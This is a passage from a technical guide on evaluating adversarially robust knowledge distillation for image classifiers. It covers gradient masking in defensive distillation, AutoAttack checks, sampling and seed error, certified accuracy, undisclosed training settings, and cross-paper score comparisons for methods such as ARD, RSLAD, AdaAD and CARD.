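The ranking among distillation methods is more stable than the scores. Among the same ten students, the five methods ranked in the same order under both attacks with either teacher. But when Lee and Chung tested SAAD against six other methods with the Chen2021 WRN-34-20 as teacher, IAD fell from fifth of seven under PGD-20 to last under AutoAttack, although the bottom three were within 0.4 points of each other. PGD-20 can therefore help narrow down a list of methods, but it is a poor basis for claiming that distillation beats TRADES.

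### Defensive distillation and misleading gradients

A score can also be wrong by far more than 5 points. Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed as a protection for ordinary networks, seemed to stop nearly every attack and in fact stopped almost none. It involves neither a robust teacher nor an attack during training:

1. Train a teacher in the normal way, but with a high softmax temperature $T$.
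2. Record its soft labels for the training images.
3. Train a second network on those labels at the same temperature, then use it at a temperature of 1.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) rebuilt the defence for handwritten digits at temperature $T = 100$. An existing attack turned individual pixels fully on or off until the network gave a chosen wrong answer or the attack had changed 112 pixels. At this temperature, the defence was already known to cut that attack's success rate to 0.45%.

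The attack kept selecting the wrong pixels because the distilled network's logits were so large. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The average total size of the logits for an image was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. The attack used the gradients of the logits and gave equal weight to all logit changes of the same size. But raising a logit from −100 to −90 has no effect on the answer, while lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change it.

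Using the gradient of the network's final output doesn't help by itself. Multiplying the cat picture's logits of 5, 3 and 0 by 100 lowers the probability of "dog" to about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. The computer rounds it to 0 and the probability of "cat" to 1, so the cross-entropy gradient is exactly 0 and PGD's steps don't change the picture.

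Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again before the softmax, which restored the gradients. They also followed the gradient of the output instead of the logits, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The new attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, so the defence gave no real protection.

Several checks now in use would have caught this:

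- Compare the size of the logits with those of an ordinary network. An 80-fold difference is a warning.
- Divide the logits by a constant and attack again. This can't change any prediction, so if accuracy under attack falls, the earlier score was wrong. AutoAttack's APGD-T, with its scale-free loss, makes this manual step mostly unnecessary.
- Run an attack that uses no gradients. It should do worse than one that does.
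- Raise the budget to 128/255. The attacker can then turn every image the same shade of grey, so true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 10%. If the measured figure is higher, the attack is failing.

AutoAttack partly automates the gradient-free check. Croce and colleagues added a warning that appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Their example is a model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the reduction. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.40%. AutoAttack can therefore overestimate robustness. A student that triggers the warning, makes random choices or rounds its inputs needs an attack designed for it.

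Robust distillation at a high temperature doesn't necessarily give the student unusually large logits. ARD divides the teacher's and the student's logits by the same temperature, so a student that matches a teacher with ordinary-sized logits ends up with ordinary-sized logits too. But a label term computed at a high temperature pushes the student's logits up, so it is worth checking their size when α is below 1.

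The evidence for current methods is reassuring. Lee and Chung ran three gradient-free attacks on eight distilled ResNet-18s: Square Attack, SPSA (which estimates gradients from random probes) and RayS (which uses only the predicted class). Every student was more accurate under each of these attacks than under PGD-20 or C&W. The smallest gap was for IGDM, with 49.67% accuracy under RayS and 48.58% under PGD-20. Comparing overall accuracies is a weaker test than AutoAttack's warning, which depends on how many images only Square Attack can break.

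### Sampling error and seeds

A robust accuracy also depends on which images happen to be in the test set. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 10,000 images and an accuracy of 50%, that is 0.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 51%.

Comparing two students on the same images is more precise than using separate test sets, because the images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that, out of $n$ images, only student A withstands the attack on $b$ and only student B on $c$. A's lead is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. If the students differ on 10% of 10,000 images, split 550 to 450, A leads by 1 point with a standard error of 0.32, which is unlikely to be luck. A split of 520 to 480 would give a lead of 0.4 points, which could easily be luck. Treating the scores as if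 they came from separate test sets would give a standard error of 0.7, too large to confirm even the 1-point lead.

The figure of 10% is realistic but perhaps low. Lee and Chung compared the best and last checkpoints of ResNet-18s over 10 seeds. With adversarial training, the last checkpoint got 10.2% of test images wrong that the best had got right, and got 3.3% right that the best had got wrong, so the two differed on 13.5%. With TRADES, they differed on 11.0%. These rates give standard errors of 0.36 and 0.33 points. Students trained by different methods may differ more often, and at 20% the standard error would be 0.45 points. Saving the result for each image lets researchers count the differences instead of guessing.

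The randomness of the attack hardly affects measured robustness. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on four models and got very similar results across seeds. For another attack, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) reports a standard deviation of 0.01 points over four runs.

Training seeds affect measured robustness more. Lee and Chung give standard deviations over three seeds for 56 combinations of method, student, teacher and dataset. Under AutoAttack, the deviations range from 0.03 to 0.60 points. Each estimate is unreliable because, with only three runs, the true deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the estimate. Pooling all 56 gives about 0.25 points, which is a better guess for a student with no repeated runs. With that deviation, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.35 points with one run each and 0.2 with three runs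 each.

Much of this variation may be the same noise as the sampling error. If two equally good runs disagree on 10% of the test images, chance alone would spread each run's score by 0.22 points, close to the 0.25 observed. Adding the two errors would therefore count some of the noise twice. For ordinary accuracy, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Jordan that seeds scoring higher on one test set scored no higher, on average, on another. If the same holds for robust accuracy, reporting the best of several seeds raises the reported accuracy without finding a better student.

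### What attacks cannot prove

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on the student's true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within the budget changes the student's answer. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the student classifies correctly and that have such a proof, provides this lower bound.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained students for both measures. Their method, AD-CERT, combines ARD's KL term at a temperature of 1 with a term that makes proofs easier:

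$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big) + \alpha L_{\text{IBP}}$$

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each pixel with the range of values the budget allows and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. If a unit subtracts a value between 0.1 and 0.3 from one between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. If the correct class scores highest throughout the final ranges, no permitted perturbation can change the answer. The ranges become too wide in deep networks because the calculation ignores that different units depend on the same pixels. Training on $L_{\text{IBP}}$ keeps the ranges narrow, and a more precise verifier then produces the final proofs.

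The results below are for small seven-layer networks on CIFAR-10. CC-DIST is an earlier method that matches the teacher's internal features.

| Network | Budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, adversarial training | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| AD-CERT student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| AD-CERT student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| CC-DIST student | 2/255 | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |

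The AD-CERT student's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is known to within a point, but its clean accuracy is nearly 20 points lower than its teacher's. The teacher's robust accuracy has almost no lower bound, because the verifier could not certify any of the ten images tested within 1,000 seconds. The teacher may still be robust despite the resulting figure of about 0%, and ten failures are compatible with a certified accuracy of up to about 26%.

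At 2/255, CC-DIST is 1.6 points ahead of AD-CERT under AutoAttack but 5.4 points behind in certified accuracy. Either student could be more robust, because CC-DIST's true robust accuracy lies between 59.80% and 69.97%, a range that contains all of AD-CERT's. When a student is trained only with ARD, RSLAD or AdaAD, no term in the loss makes its robustness easier to prove, and its published score is normally an upper limit with no useful lower limit.

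Certified robustness can also vary widely between seeds. In a setting without distillation, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across 10 seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and the worst.

Both measures also apply to only one attack budget and one kind of image. Lee and Chung's ARD student, trained on CIFAR-10, had a robust accuracy of 40.79% under AutoAttack on the normal test set, 25.87% under attack on shifted or corrupted images, and 18.25% against six types of attack absent from training, including attacks with larger budgets. SAAD scored highest on all three tests, but RSLAD, which had the lowest AutoAttack score of the eight students, came fourth against the unfamiliar attacks.

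## Recovering settings that a paper leaves out

Retraining a student model from its published description nearly always requires guessing some settings, and a wrong guess can change robust accuracy by several points. If the rerun then scores lower than the paper reported, nobody can tell whether the method or the guess caused the difference.

### What a rerun needs

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
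| Teacher | The exact weights file, its input scaling, and its clean and AutoAttack accuracy |
| Loss weights | Every coefficient, and whether it changes during training |
| Temperature | Its value, the terms that use it, and whether the loss includes the factor $t^2$ |
| KL divergence | Which distribution comes first, and whether the code averages over classes as well as images |
| Training attack | Loss, budget, steps, step size, starting point and normalisation mode |
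| Optimiser | Type, momentum, weight decay and batch size |
| Schedule | Number of epochs, first learning rate, and the epochs at which it falls |
| Weight averaging | When it starts, how often it updates, and which network the test uses |
| Checkpoint | The selection rule and the images it uses |
| Seeds | Number of runs, and whether the score is a mean or the best run |

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. The normalisation mode determines which mean and spread batch normalisation uses to rescale a layer's values. In training mode it uses those of the current batch, and in evaluation mode it uses running averages from earlier batches. The training attack can run in either mode, and papers often leave out which one was used.

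### How much the ordinary settings matter

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang et al., 2020) lists the settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. Learning rates ran from 0.01 to 0.3, batch sizes from 32 to 256 and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. Weight decay was 1e-4, 2e-4 or 5e-4.

Two of these recipes look almost the same. The TRADES code used a weight decay of 2e-4, started its attacks from Gaussian noise and ran them in evaluation mode. Rice and colleagues used 5e-4, a uniform random start and training mode. Pang and colleagues found that the two recipes can differ by about 5 points of robust accuracy. They also changed settings one at a time on a ResNet-18:

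| Change from the default | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Attack in evaluation mode | 83.48% | 53.64% | 48.75% |
| Learning rate warms up over 10 epochs | 82.45% | 53.43% | 48.26% |
| Batch size 512 instead of 128 | 83.40% | 50.69% | – |
| Batch size 512, learning rate 0.4 instead of 0.1 | 82.16% | 53.36% | – |
| Adam instead of SGD with momentum | 83.20% | 48.87% | 44.04% |

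The normalisation mode mainly affects clean accuracy. Across six networks, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points. Weight decay is therefore more likely to have caused most of the 5-point difference, and Pang and colleagues report that a slightly different weight decay alone can lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. A low weight decay made the network learn faster but overfit more. An unstated batch size matters less if the learning rate is scaled in proportion to it, as the two rows for 512 show.

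These networks had no teacher, and Pang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets or training frameworks. Later results show that ordinary settings matter just as much in distillation. For example, when Lee and Chung added weight averaging to ARD, its AutoAttack accuracy rose by 5.3 points with the Gowal2021 WRN-28-10 as teacher. SAAD uses weight averaging by default, but this detail appears only in an appendix, and the starting point, epoch 95, appears only in a line of pseudocode.

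Training length can also favour one method. Zi and colleagues trained RSLAD for 300 epochs but ARD and IAD for 200, and adversarial training and TRADES for 100. In their supplement they reran all four baselines for 300. These are AutoAttack accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Epochs | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 100 | 45.83% | 43.64% |
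| Adversarial training | 300 | 44.73% | 40.99% |
| TRADES | 100 | 49.23% | 49.27% |
| TRADES | 300 | 49.50% | 47.59% |
| ARD | 200 | 49.19% | 48.90% |
| ARD | 300 | 49.70% | 48.72% |
| IAD | 200 | 49.10% | 48.48% |
| IAD | 300 | 49.54% | 48.60% |
| RSLAD | 300 | 51.49% | 51.32% |

With equally long training, RSLAD's lead at the best checkpoint shrinks by about a fifth, to 1.79 points over ARD and 1.95 over IAD. At the last checkpoint, its lead over ARD grows slightly because ARD loses a little robustness with longer training. Zi and colleagues write that the last checkpoints of TRADES, ARD and IAD all get worse with longer training, but IAD's AutoAttack score rises by 0.12 points.

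Training for more epochs doesn't always help, since even the best checkpoint from adversarial training is 1.1 points worse with longer training. This matters for AdaAD because the example commands that Huang and colleagues publish with their code train the adversarial training baseline for 110 epochs and AdaAD for 200. The baseline may well be stronger at 110 epochs than it would be at 200.

### An audit of eight methods

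The table shows where each method's settings appear. "Missing" means that neither the paper nor any linked code gives the setting. "Not in the paper" means that the paper omits the setting, but the public code may include it. "Not checked" means that the setting may or may not be available.

CARD adds a second round of training to an existing method such as AdaAD. The finished student stays fixed and supplies targets for 20 more epochs of teacher training. The student then trains for another 30 epochs with the refined teacher.

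| Method | In the main text | In an appendix or the code's README | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Loss weights, temperature and its squared factor, attack loss, steps and start, optimiser, weight decay, schedule | – | Not in the paper: teacher weights file, batch size, normalisation mode, KL averaging, checkpoint rule, seeds |
| RSLAD | Loss, temperature, number of attack steps | Training length, sweep of the loss weights, teacher weights file, KL scaling | Not checked: optimiser, weight decay, batch size, attack start, normalisation mode, weight averaging |
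| IAD | Weighting formula, warm-up length | Training length, in RSLAD's supplement | Not checked: all other settings |
| AdaAD | Loss, weight of the clean term | Teacher, epochs, batch size, attack budget and steps, first learning rate | Not in the README: temperature, weight decay, epochs at which the learning rate falls. Not checked: all other settings |
| IGDM | Loss | Weight for each dataset, in SAAD's appendix | Not checked: all other settings |
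| PeerAiD | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| SAAD | Teacher names, number of seeds | IGDM weight, KL order, attack steps and start, optimiser, weight decay, batch size, schedule, weight averaging | Not in the paper: temperature, a coefficient in the attack, normalisation mode, checkpoint rule |
| CARD | For the teacher: loss weight, temperature, KL order, attack steps, optimiser, weight decay, batch size, schedule. For the student: number of extra epochs | – | Missing: teacher weights file, the student's learning rate in the extra epochs, attack start, normalisation mode, checkpoint rule, seeds |

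Lee and Chung disclose many of their settings, but almost all of them are in the appendix. For example, the name "Gowal2021Improving" fits two teachers in their list, a WRN-28-10 and a PreActResNet-18, and only the appendix gives the full RobustBench identifiers that tell them apart.

CARD's missing learning rate is the most serious gap in the table. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues raised a MobileNetV2's AutoAttack accuracy from 25.55% with AdaAD to 26.40% with CARD. Training for the extra 30 epochs with the original teacher gave 26.15%, so 0.60 of the 0.85 points came from epochs whose learning rate is unknown. With a ResNet-18, the extra epochs gave only 0.12 of 0.39 points. A typical schedule starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.001, and "continue training" could refer to either rate.

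### Factors that change the size of the loss

The factor $t^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. In ARD, $t$ is 30 on CIFAR-10, so leaving the factor out makes the distillation loss 900 times smaller.

In the cat picture example, the teacher's logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, and the student's are 5, 0 and 3. At a temperature of 30, the KL divergence is 0.0032. Multiplying it by the squared temperature, 900, gives 2.88.

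ARD uses no label term on CIFAR-10, so the mistake scales down the whole loss. It doesn't scale down weight decay, which the optimiser applies separately. If $g$ is the correct gradient, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay, each update (ignoring momentum) becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\Big(\frac{g}{900} + \lambda\theta\Big) = \theta - \frac{\eta}{900}\big(g + 900\,\lambda\theta\big)$$

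ARD's learning rate of 0.1 then acts like 0.00011, and its weight decay of 2e-4 acts like 0.18. The student's weights would shrink towards zero and it would hardly learn from the teacher, which would be easy to notice.

Leaving out the $t^2$ factor is harder to spot on CIFAR-100, where $t$ is 5 and the distillation and label terms have weights of 0.93 and 0.07. In the cat example, the weighted distillation loss is 2.07 with the factor and 0.083 without it, while the weighted label loss is 0.050 in both cases. Omitting the factor therefore raises the label's share of the total from 2% to 38%. The student would still train and reach a plausible clean accuracy, but ARD's robust accuracy falls steeply as labels gain weight.

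PyTorch's default averaging over classes also changes the scale of the loss, making it 10 times smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 for the same divergence per image. Zi and colleagues multiply the loss by 10 on CIFAR-100 to compensate, but they explain this only in the notes to their code. By the same rule, Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes, would need a factor of 20.

The effects of these conventions multiply. With $t^2 = 25$, ARD's printed weight of 0.93 on CIFAR-100 becomes an effective weight of 23.25 on each image's divergence if the loss is summed over the 100 classes, or 0.23 if it is averaged over them.

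### The order of the KL divergence

Goldblum and colleagues write ARD's divergence with the student first, while Lee and Chung write it with the teacher first. The mismatch may come from PyTorch's divergence function, which takes the student's log-probabilities as its first argument and the teacher's probabilities as its second, but computes the divergence with the teacher first. Copying the argument order into a formula therefore reverses the divergence.

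The order matters most when an attack fools the student badly. Suppose the teacher gives cat 0.80, dog 0.15 and truck 0.05, and the attacked student gives 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. With the teacher first, the gradient for the student's "cat" logit is 0.01 − 0.80 = −0.79. With the student first, it is

$$S_{\text{cat}}\Big(\ln\frac{S_{\text{cat}}}{T_{\text{cat}}} - \mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,T)\Big) = 0.01\,(-4.38 - 1.78) = -0.06$$

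The gradient towards the right answer is about 13 times weaker on the kind of image that robust training is supposed to correct. When the student is only mildly wrong, the two orders give similar gradients.

A few known answers reveal which conventions a piece of code follows. The teacher's logits are 5, 3 and 0 throughout, and the batch contains one image:

| Student's logits | Temperature | Loss | What the code does |
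|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 3 | 30 | 2.88 | Includes $t^2$, sums over classes |
| 5, 0, 3 | 30 | 0.96 | Includes $t^2$, averages over classes |
| 5, 0, 3 | 30 | 0.0032 | Omits $t^2$, sums over classes |
| 5, 0, 3 | 30 | 0.0011 | Omits $t^2$, averages over classes |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.70 | Puts the teacher first (0.23 if it averages) |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.37 | Puts the student first (0.46 if it averages) |

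### Where published versions disagree

Some settings are in print more than once, with different values or formulas.

| Item | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| ARD, training attack | The objective applies the temperature to the student's output | The algorithm does not |
| RSLAD, KL loss on CIFAR-100 | The paper's formula has no extra factor | The README multiplies by 10 |
| AdaAD, larger training budget | The paper reports its gains at 32/255 | The README's command uses 16/255, with steps of 4/255 |
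| AdaAD, CIFAR-10 teacher | "WRD34_20" in the README's commands | "WRN34_20" on RobustBench |
| IGDM, second image | $x-\delta$ in SAAD's comparison of methods | $x$ in SAAD's own loss |
| SAAD, linear approximation in the attack | The final objective approximates the student | The algorithm approximates the teacher |

The first row matters even though PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, because the temperature changes the attack's direction as well as the gradient's size. If a student gives the cat picture logits of 5, 3 and 0, "dog" gets 95% of the attack's push towards the wrong classes at a temperature of 1 but only 52% at 30. At 30, nearly half the push goes towards "truck", which is much less likely to overtake "cat".

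AdaAD's published command for the larger budget does not use the 32/255 budget behind the paper's best scores. Anyone who wants to run 32/255 also has to choose a step size. The command doubles both the budget and the step, so doubling the step again to 8/255 would follow the pattern.

IGDM compares how the student's and teacher's logits change between two images. Lee and Chung give the term as

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta)-T(x-\delta)\ \|\ S(x+\delta)-S(x-\delta)\big)$$

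when they list earlier methods, but as

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta)-T(x)\ \|\ S(x+\delta)-S(x)\big)$$

when they define the loss that SAAD uses. The first form spans twice the distance, and the second-order errors cancel in it. In the second form they remain. The size of the loss changes as well. A KL divergence compares probabilities, so the code must first turn the differences into probabilities, presumably with a softmax, although neither formula shows one.

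Suppose there are two classes, and from $x-\delta$ to $x+\delta$ the "cat" logit falls by 0.2 in the teacher and 0.6 in the student, while the other logit stays the same. The first form, which uses these changes, gives a loss of 0.0194. The second form uses the changes from $x$ to $x+\delta$, which are half as large if the networks are linear, and gives 0.0050. For small changes, a weight of 20 in the first form has about the same effect as a weight of 80 in the second, so anyone who copies the weight also needs to copy the matching formula.

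The linear approximation in SAAD's attack is similarly unclear. Lee and Chung first approximate the teacher's whole output, but their printed objective approximates the student instead, which would not reduce the number of teacher gradients to compute. Their algorithm adjusts only the teacher's logit for the correct class. The algorithm is the version to implement because it saves the time they claim.

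The algorithm multiplies the adjustment by a coefficient $\lambda_{\text{in}}$, for which the paper gives no value. The student trains against quite different attacks depending on this value. At 0, the teacher's output stays fixed at its value on the clean image, which makes the attack the same as RSLAD's. At 1, the attack roughly follows AdaAD's.

### Settings that change with the dataset

Even a fully disclosed setting may not help on new data. Following IGDM's original design, Lee and Chung set the IGDM weight to 1 on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-100 and 10 on Tiny-ImageNet. These datasets have 10, 100 and 200 classes, so the weight doesn't simply rise with the number of classes. Three values are too few to suggest any other rule, so there is no default weight for a new dataset.

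Filling in a missing setting with the value used for another dataset can greatly reduce robustness. SAAD-C weights its clean-image term at 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet but 0.2 on CIFAR-10. In a sweep on CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.5 gave 40.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly 10 points lower than with no clean-image term.

Li and colleagues set the weight of CARD's clean-image term to 0.2 in the first round and 0.7 in the second, after a sweep on CIFAR-10. They also report results on CIFAR-100 and on ten classes of Tiny-ImageNet, but give no separate weights for those datasets. They say they chose the weights on "validation performance" but don't mention holding out any CIFAR-10 training images, so they may have used the test set.

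### Filling the gaps

The public code is the first place to look, including the default values in its source files. The README for AdaAD gives complete commands, but they don't set the weight decay, so the code's default applies. They also specify a "piecewise" learning-rate schedule without giving the epochs at which the rate falls. Code changes after publication, so the exact version is worth recording, along with the version of PyTorch. Zi and colleagues used PyTorch 1.3, while Huang and colleagues used 1.8.1.

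Released weights can be used to check the evaluation and sometimes the training. The downloaded teacher should reproduce its published clean accuracy almost exactly, because that test involves no randomness. The TRADES WideResNet that Zi and colleagues used has a published accuracy of 84.92% on clean images and 53.08% under AutoAttack. A clean accuracy that is off by a point or more usually means the wrong file or the wrong input scaling, and there is no point training a student until the figures match. If the release also includes the student, testing it separates errors in evaluation from errors in training. A saved checkpoint may also contain the optimiser's state, including its learning rate and weight decay.

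If a paper and its code disagree, the code is usually the better guide to how the experiment was run, provided it is the version that produced the published results. The paper's formula may still describe what the inventors intended. A careful researcher rerunning the experiment follows the code and mentions the difference.

The next source is later reruns by other groups, which often give complete recipes, though not necessarily the original paper's settings. Lee and Chung train every method with a weight decay of 5e-4, a batch size of 128 and 200 epochs. Their batch size is workable for ARD, whose paper gives none, but their weight decay is two and a half times ARD's published value. Their summary of ARD also includes neither a temperature nor a label term. A student trained this way can be compared fairly with others trained the same way, but it doesn't reproduce the 2019 experiment.

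The original researchers may remember a setting that the paper omits. A narrow question such as "Did the attack run in training or evaluation mode?" is easier to answer than a request for all the settings. Asking it on the code's public issue page lets others find the reply.

If all of this fails, the remaining option is a search:

1. Hold out part of the training set, such as 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.
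2. Write down the candidate values and the selection rule before training anything.
3. Train one student per candidate and compare them under PGD-20 on the held-out images.
4. Retrain with the chosen value on new seeds, and only then use the test set.

If two students disagree on 10% of the images, the difference in their accuracy on 5,000 held-out images has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points. Differences below a point are therefore mostly noise, so it is sensible to choose among near-equal candidates by taking the value closest to a published one. For IGDM's weight on a new dataset, candidates of 1, 3, 10 and 30 would cover slightly more than the published range.

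The search can be slow. At the 1.17 epochs per hour that Lee and Chung measured for AdaAD with IGDM, testing four candidates takes 28 days. Shorter runs help only if they include a cut in the learning rate, because robust overfitting usually starts after that cut. Searching with a PGD attack on the student alone and then confirming the chosen value with the full method is also faster.

A search for missing settings should start with weight decay, weight averaging, the loss scale and the checkpoint rule, because each can change robust accuracy by several points. A reasonable default will do for the normalisation mode and learning-rate warm-up, which changed AutoAttack accuracy by only a few tenths of a point in the experiments by Pang and colleagues.

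### Reporting a guess

A reader of the rerun needs to see which values came from the original work and which did not. For a rerun of CARD's first round on CIFAR-10, part of the record might look like this:

| Setting | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the clean-image term | 0.2 | Paper |
| Teacher's learning rate | 0.02, then 0.01 after epoch 10 and 0.001 after epoch 18 | Paper |
| Student's learning rate, extra 30 epochs | Best of 0.1, 0.01, 0.002 and 0.001 on 5,000 held-out images | Guess, with search |
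| Start of the attack | Random point within the budget | Guess, common default |
| Normalisation mode during the attack | Evaluation | Guess, not varied |
| Checkpoint | Last | Guess, fixed in advance |

The list includes 0.002 because the paper's only clue is a variant that trained both networks at once, in which Li and colleagues started the student at a tenth of the teacher's learning rate. The record should also include the held-out score of every candidate, because the spread shows how much the guess matters. If all four scores are within half a point of each other, the missing value hardly affects the conclusion, but if they span 3 points, the rerun can't confirm or refute a gain of 0.85.

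The wording of the result should also reflect the guesses. A rerun with four guessed settings can support "CARD did not improve on AdaAD at any of the four learning rates tried", but not the broader "CARD fails to improve on AdaAD". The narrower wording also lets the original researchers see what to correct.

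## Comparing scores across papers and testing a claimed gain

Researchers often judge a new method against an older method's score copied from another paper. This comparison works only if both groups trained and tested the older method in the same way. In their CARD paper, Li and colleagues report 48.04% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training. In their 2025 paper introducing SAAD, Lee and Chung report 40.85% for the same network, training method and test. The difference of 7.2 points is larger than almost any gain in the distillation literature.

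### The same methods in five papers

The table lists AutoAttack scores, in per cent, for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. The last row comes from *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026), which uses PreActResNet-18, a close variant. ST is squeeze training, a form of adversarial training. The IGDM column gives scores for IGDM added to AdaAD.

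| Paper | Teacher | Weight decay | Checkpoint | Adversarial training | TRADES | ARD | RSLAD | AdaAD | IGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Chung, 2025 | Chen2021, WRN-34-10 | 5e-4 | Not stated | 40.85 | 46.46 | 50.82 | 52.21 | 53.24 | 53.45 |
| Lee and Chung, 2025 | Chen2021, WRN-34-20 | 5e-4 | Not stated | 40.85 | 46.46 | 48.78 | 50.58 | 52.43 | 52.55 |
| Lee and Chung, 2026 | Chen2021, WRN-34-20 | 2e-4 | Last | – | – | 49.62 | 49.86 | 52.08 | 52.73 |
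| Li and colleagues, CARD | ST, WRN-34-10 | Each method's own | Not stated | 48.04 | 49.18 | 50.01 | 51.49 | 52.02 | 52.65 |
| Li and colleagues, CARD | ST, WRN-28-10 | Each method's own | Not stated | 48.04 | 49.18 | 49.49 | 51.90 | 51.90 | 52.75 |
| Li and colleagues, CGARD | ST, WRN-34-10 | Not stated for baselines | Not stated | 48.04 | 47.63 | 50.01 | 51.49 | 52.02 | – |
| Takahashi and colleagues | TRADES, WRN-34-10 | Not stated for baselines | Not stated | 47.76 | 49.75 | 50.28 | 51.49 | – | – |

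Reported scores vary less for the distilled students than for the baselines. ARD's scores span 2.0 points across five teachers, while TRADES scores span 3.3 points and those for plain adversarial training, which has no teacher to vary, span 7.2.

How useful distillation looks therefore depends largely on the choice of baseline. With a WRN-34-10 teacher, ARD beats plain adversarial training by 10.0 points in the 2025 paper and by 2.0 points in the CARD paper, although ARD's scores differ by only 0.8 points between the two papers.

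A baseline's score can change even between papers from the same group. The CARD and CGARD papers give the same scores for every baseline they share on CIFAR-10 with this teacher, except for TRADES on ResNet-18. That score is 49.18% in one paper and 47.63% in the other, with no explanation for the difference. ARD's lead over TRADES is 0.8 points with the first score and 2.4 points with the second.

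Papers can also report the same score without one having copied it from another. RSLAD's 51.49% appears in three of these rows and in the original RSLAD paper. The two Li papers share one result, but its match with Takahashi and colleagues' score and the original is probably a coincidence, because the other scores differ. Clean accuracy is 82.98% in the Li papers, 83.40% in Takahashi and colleagues' table and 83.38% in the original, and the PGD scores differ by up to 1.3 points.

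### How much the checkpoint explains

Lee and Chung don't say which checkpoint their 2025 scores come from, but it is almost certainly the last. With the Gowal2021 WRN-28-10 as teacher, their RSLAD students score 42.03% under PGD-20, and the reported drop from the best epoch to the last is 7.01 points. If 42.03% were the best score, the final one would be about 35%, well below the lowest final score among the distilled students in their 2026 comparison of methods, which is 40.26%.

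If Li and colleagues reported their best checkpoint, robust overfitting would explain part of the 7.2-point gap in adversarial training. In Zi and colleagues' runs, overfitting lowered an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.2 points over 100 epochs and 3.7 over 300. Lee and Chung trained for 200 epochs, so it would account for roughly a third to a half of the gap.

Checkpoint choice could explain a larger share of the gap on PGD-20, where the two papers' scores are 51.53% and 42.34%, or 9.2 points apart. Lee and Chung (2026) tracked adversarially trained ResNet-18s over 10 seeds, and their counts of gained and lost images imply that robust accuracy fell from 44.6% at the best epoch to 37.7% at the last. That drop of 6.9 points is three quarters of the gap between the two papers.

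But the best checkpoints in those runs still score 7 points below the CARD paper's baseline, so something else in the training must differ, possibly the weight decay. The final PGD-20 score is 37.7% with a weight decay of 2e-4 in the 2026 paper and 42.3% with 5e-4 in the 2025 paper. This fits Pang and colleagues' finding that a slightly different weight decay can lower the score by several points, though other settings may also differ between the two papers.

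The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100. Plain adversarial training scores 18.66% in the 2025 paper and 24.68% in the CARD paper, while TRADES scores 22.32% and 22.69%. A difference in checkpoints would produce this pattern, because TRADES overfits less than plain adversarial training. As a result, TRADES is 3.7 points ahead of plain adversarial training in the 2025 paper but 2.0 points behind it in the CARD paper.

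The problem mostly doesn't affect students distilled from a suitable teacher, such as the Chen2021 WRN-34-20. So when a paper doesn't state which checkpoint it evaluated, its distilled scores are safer to compare across papers than its adversarial training baseline.

### RSLAD's lead over ARD

Lee and Chung's two papers allow a closer comparison because both use the same type of student, trained for 200 epochs with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. RSLAD's lead over ARD still shrank from 1.80 points to 0.24.

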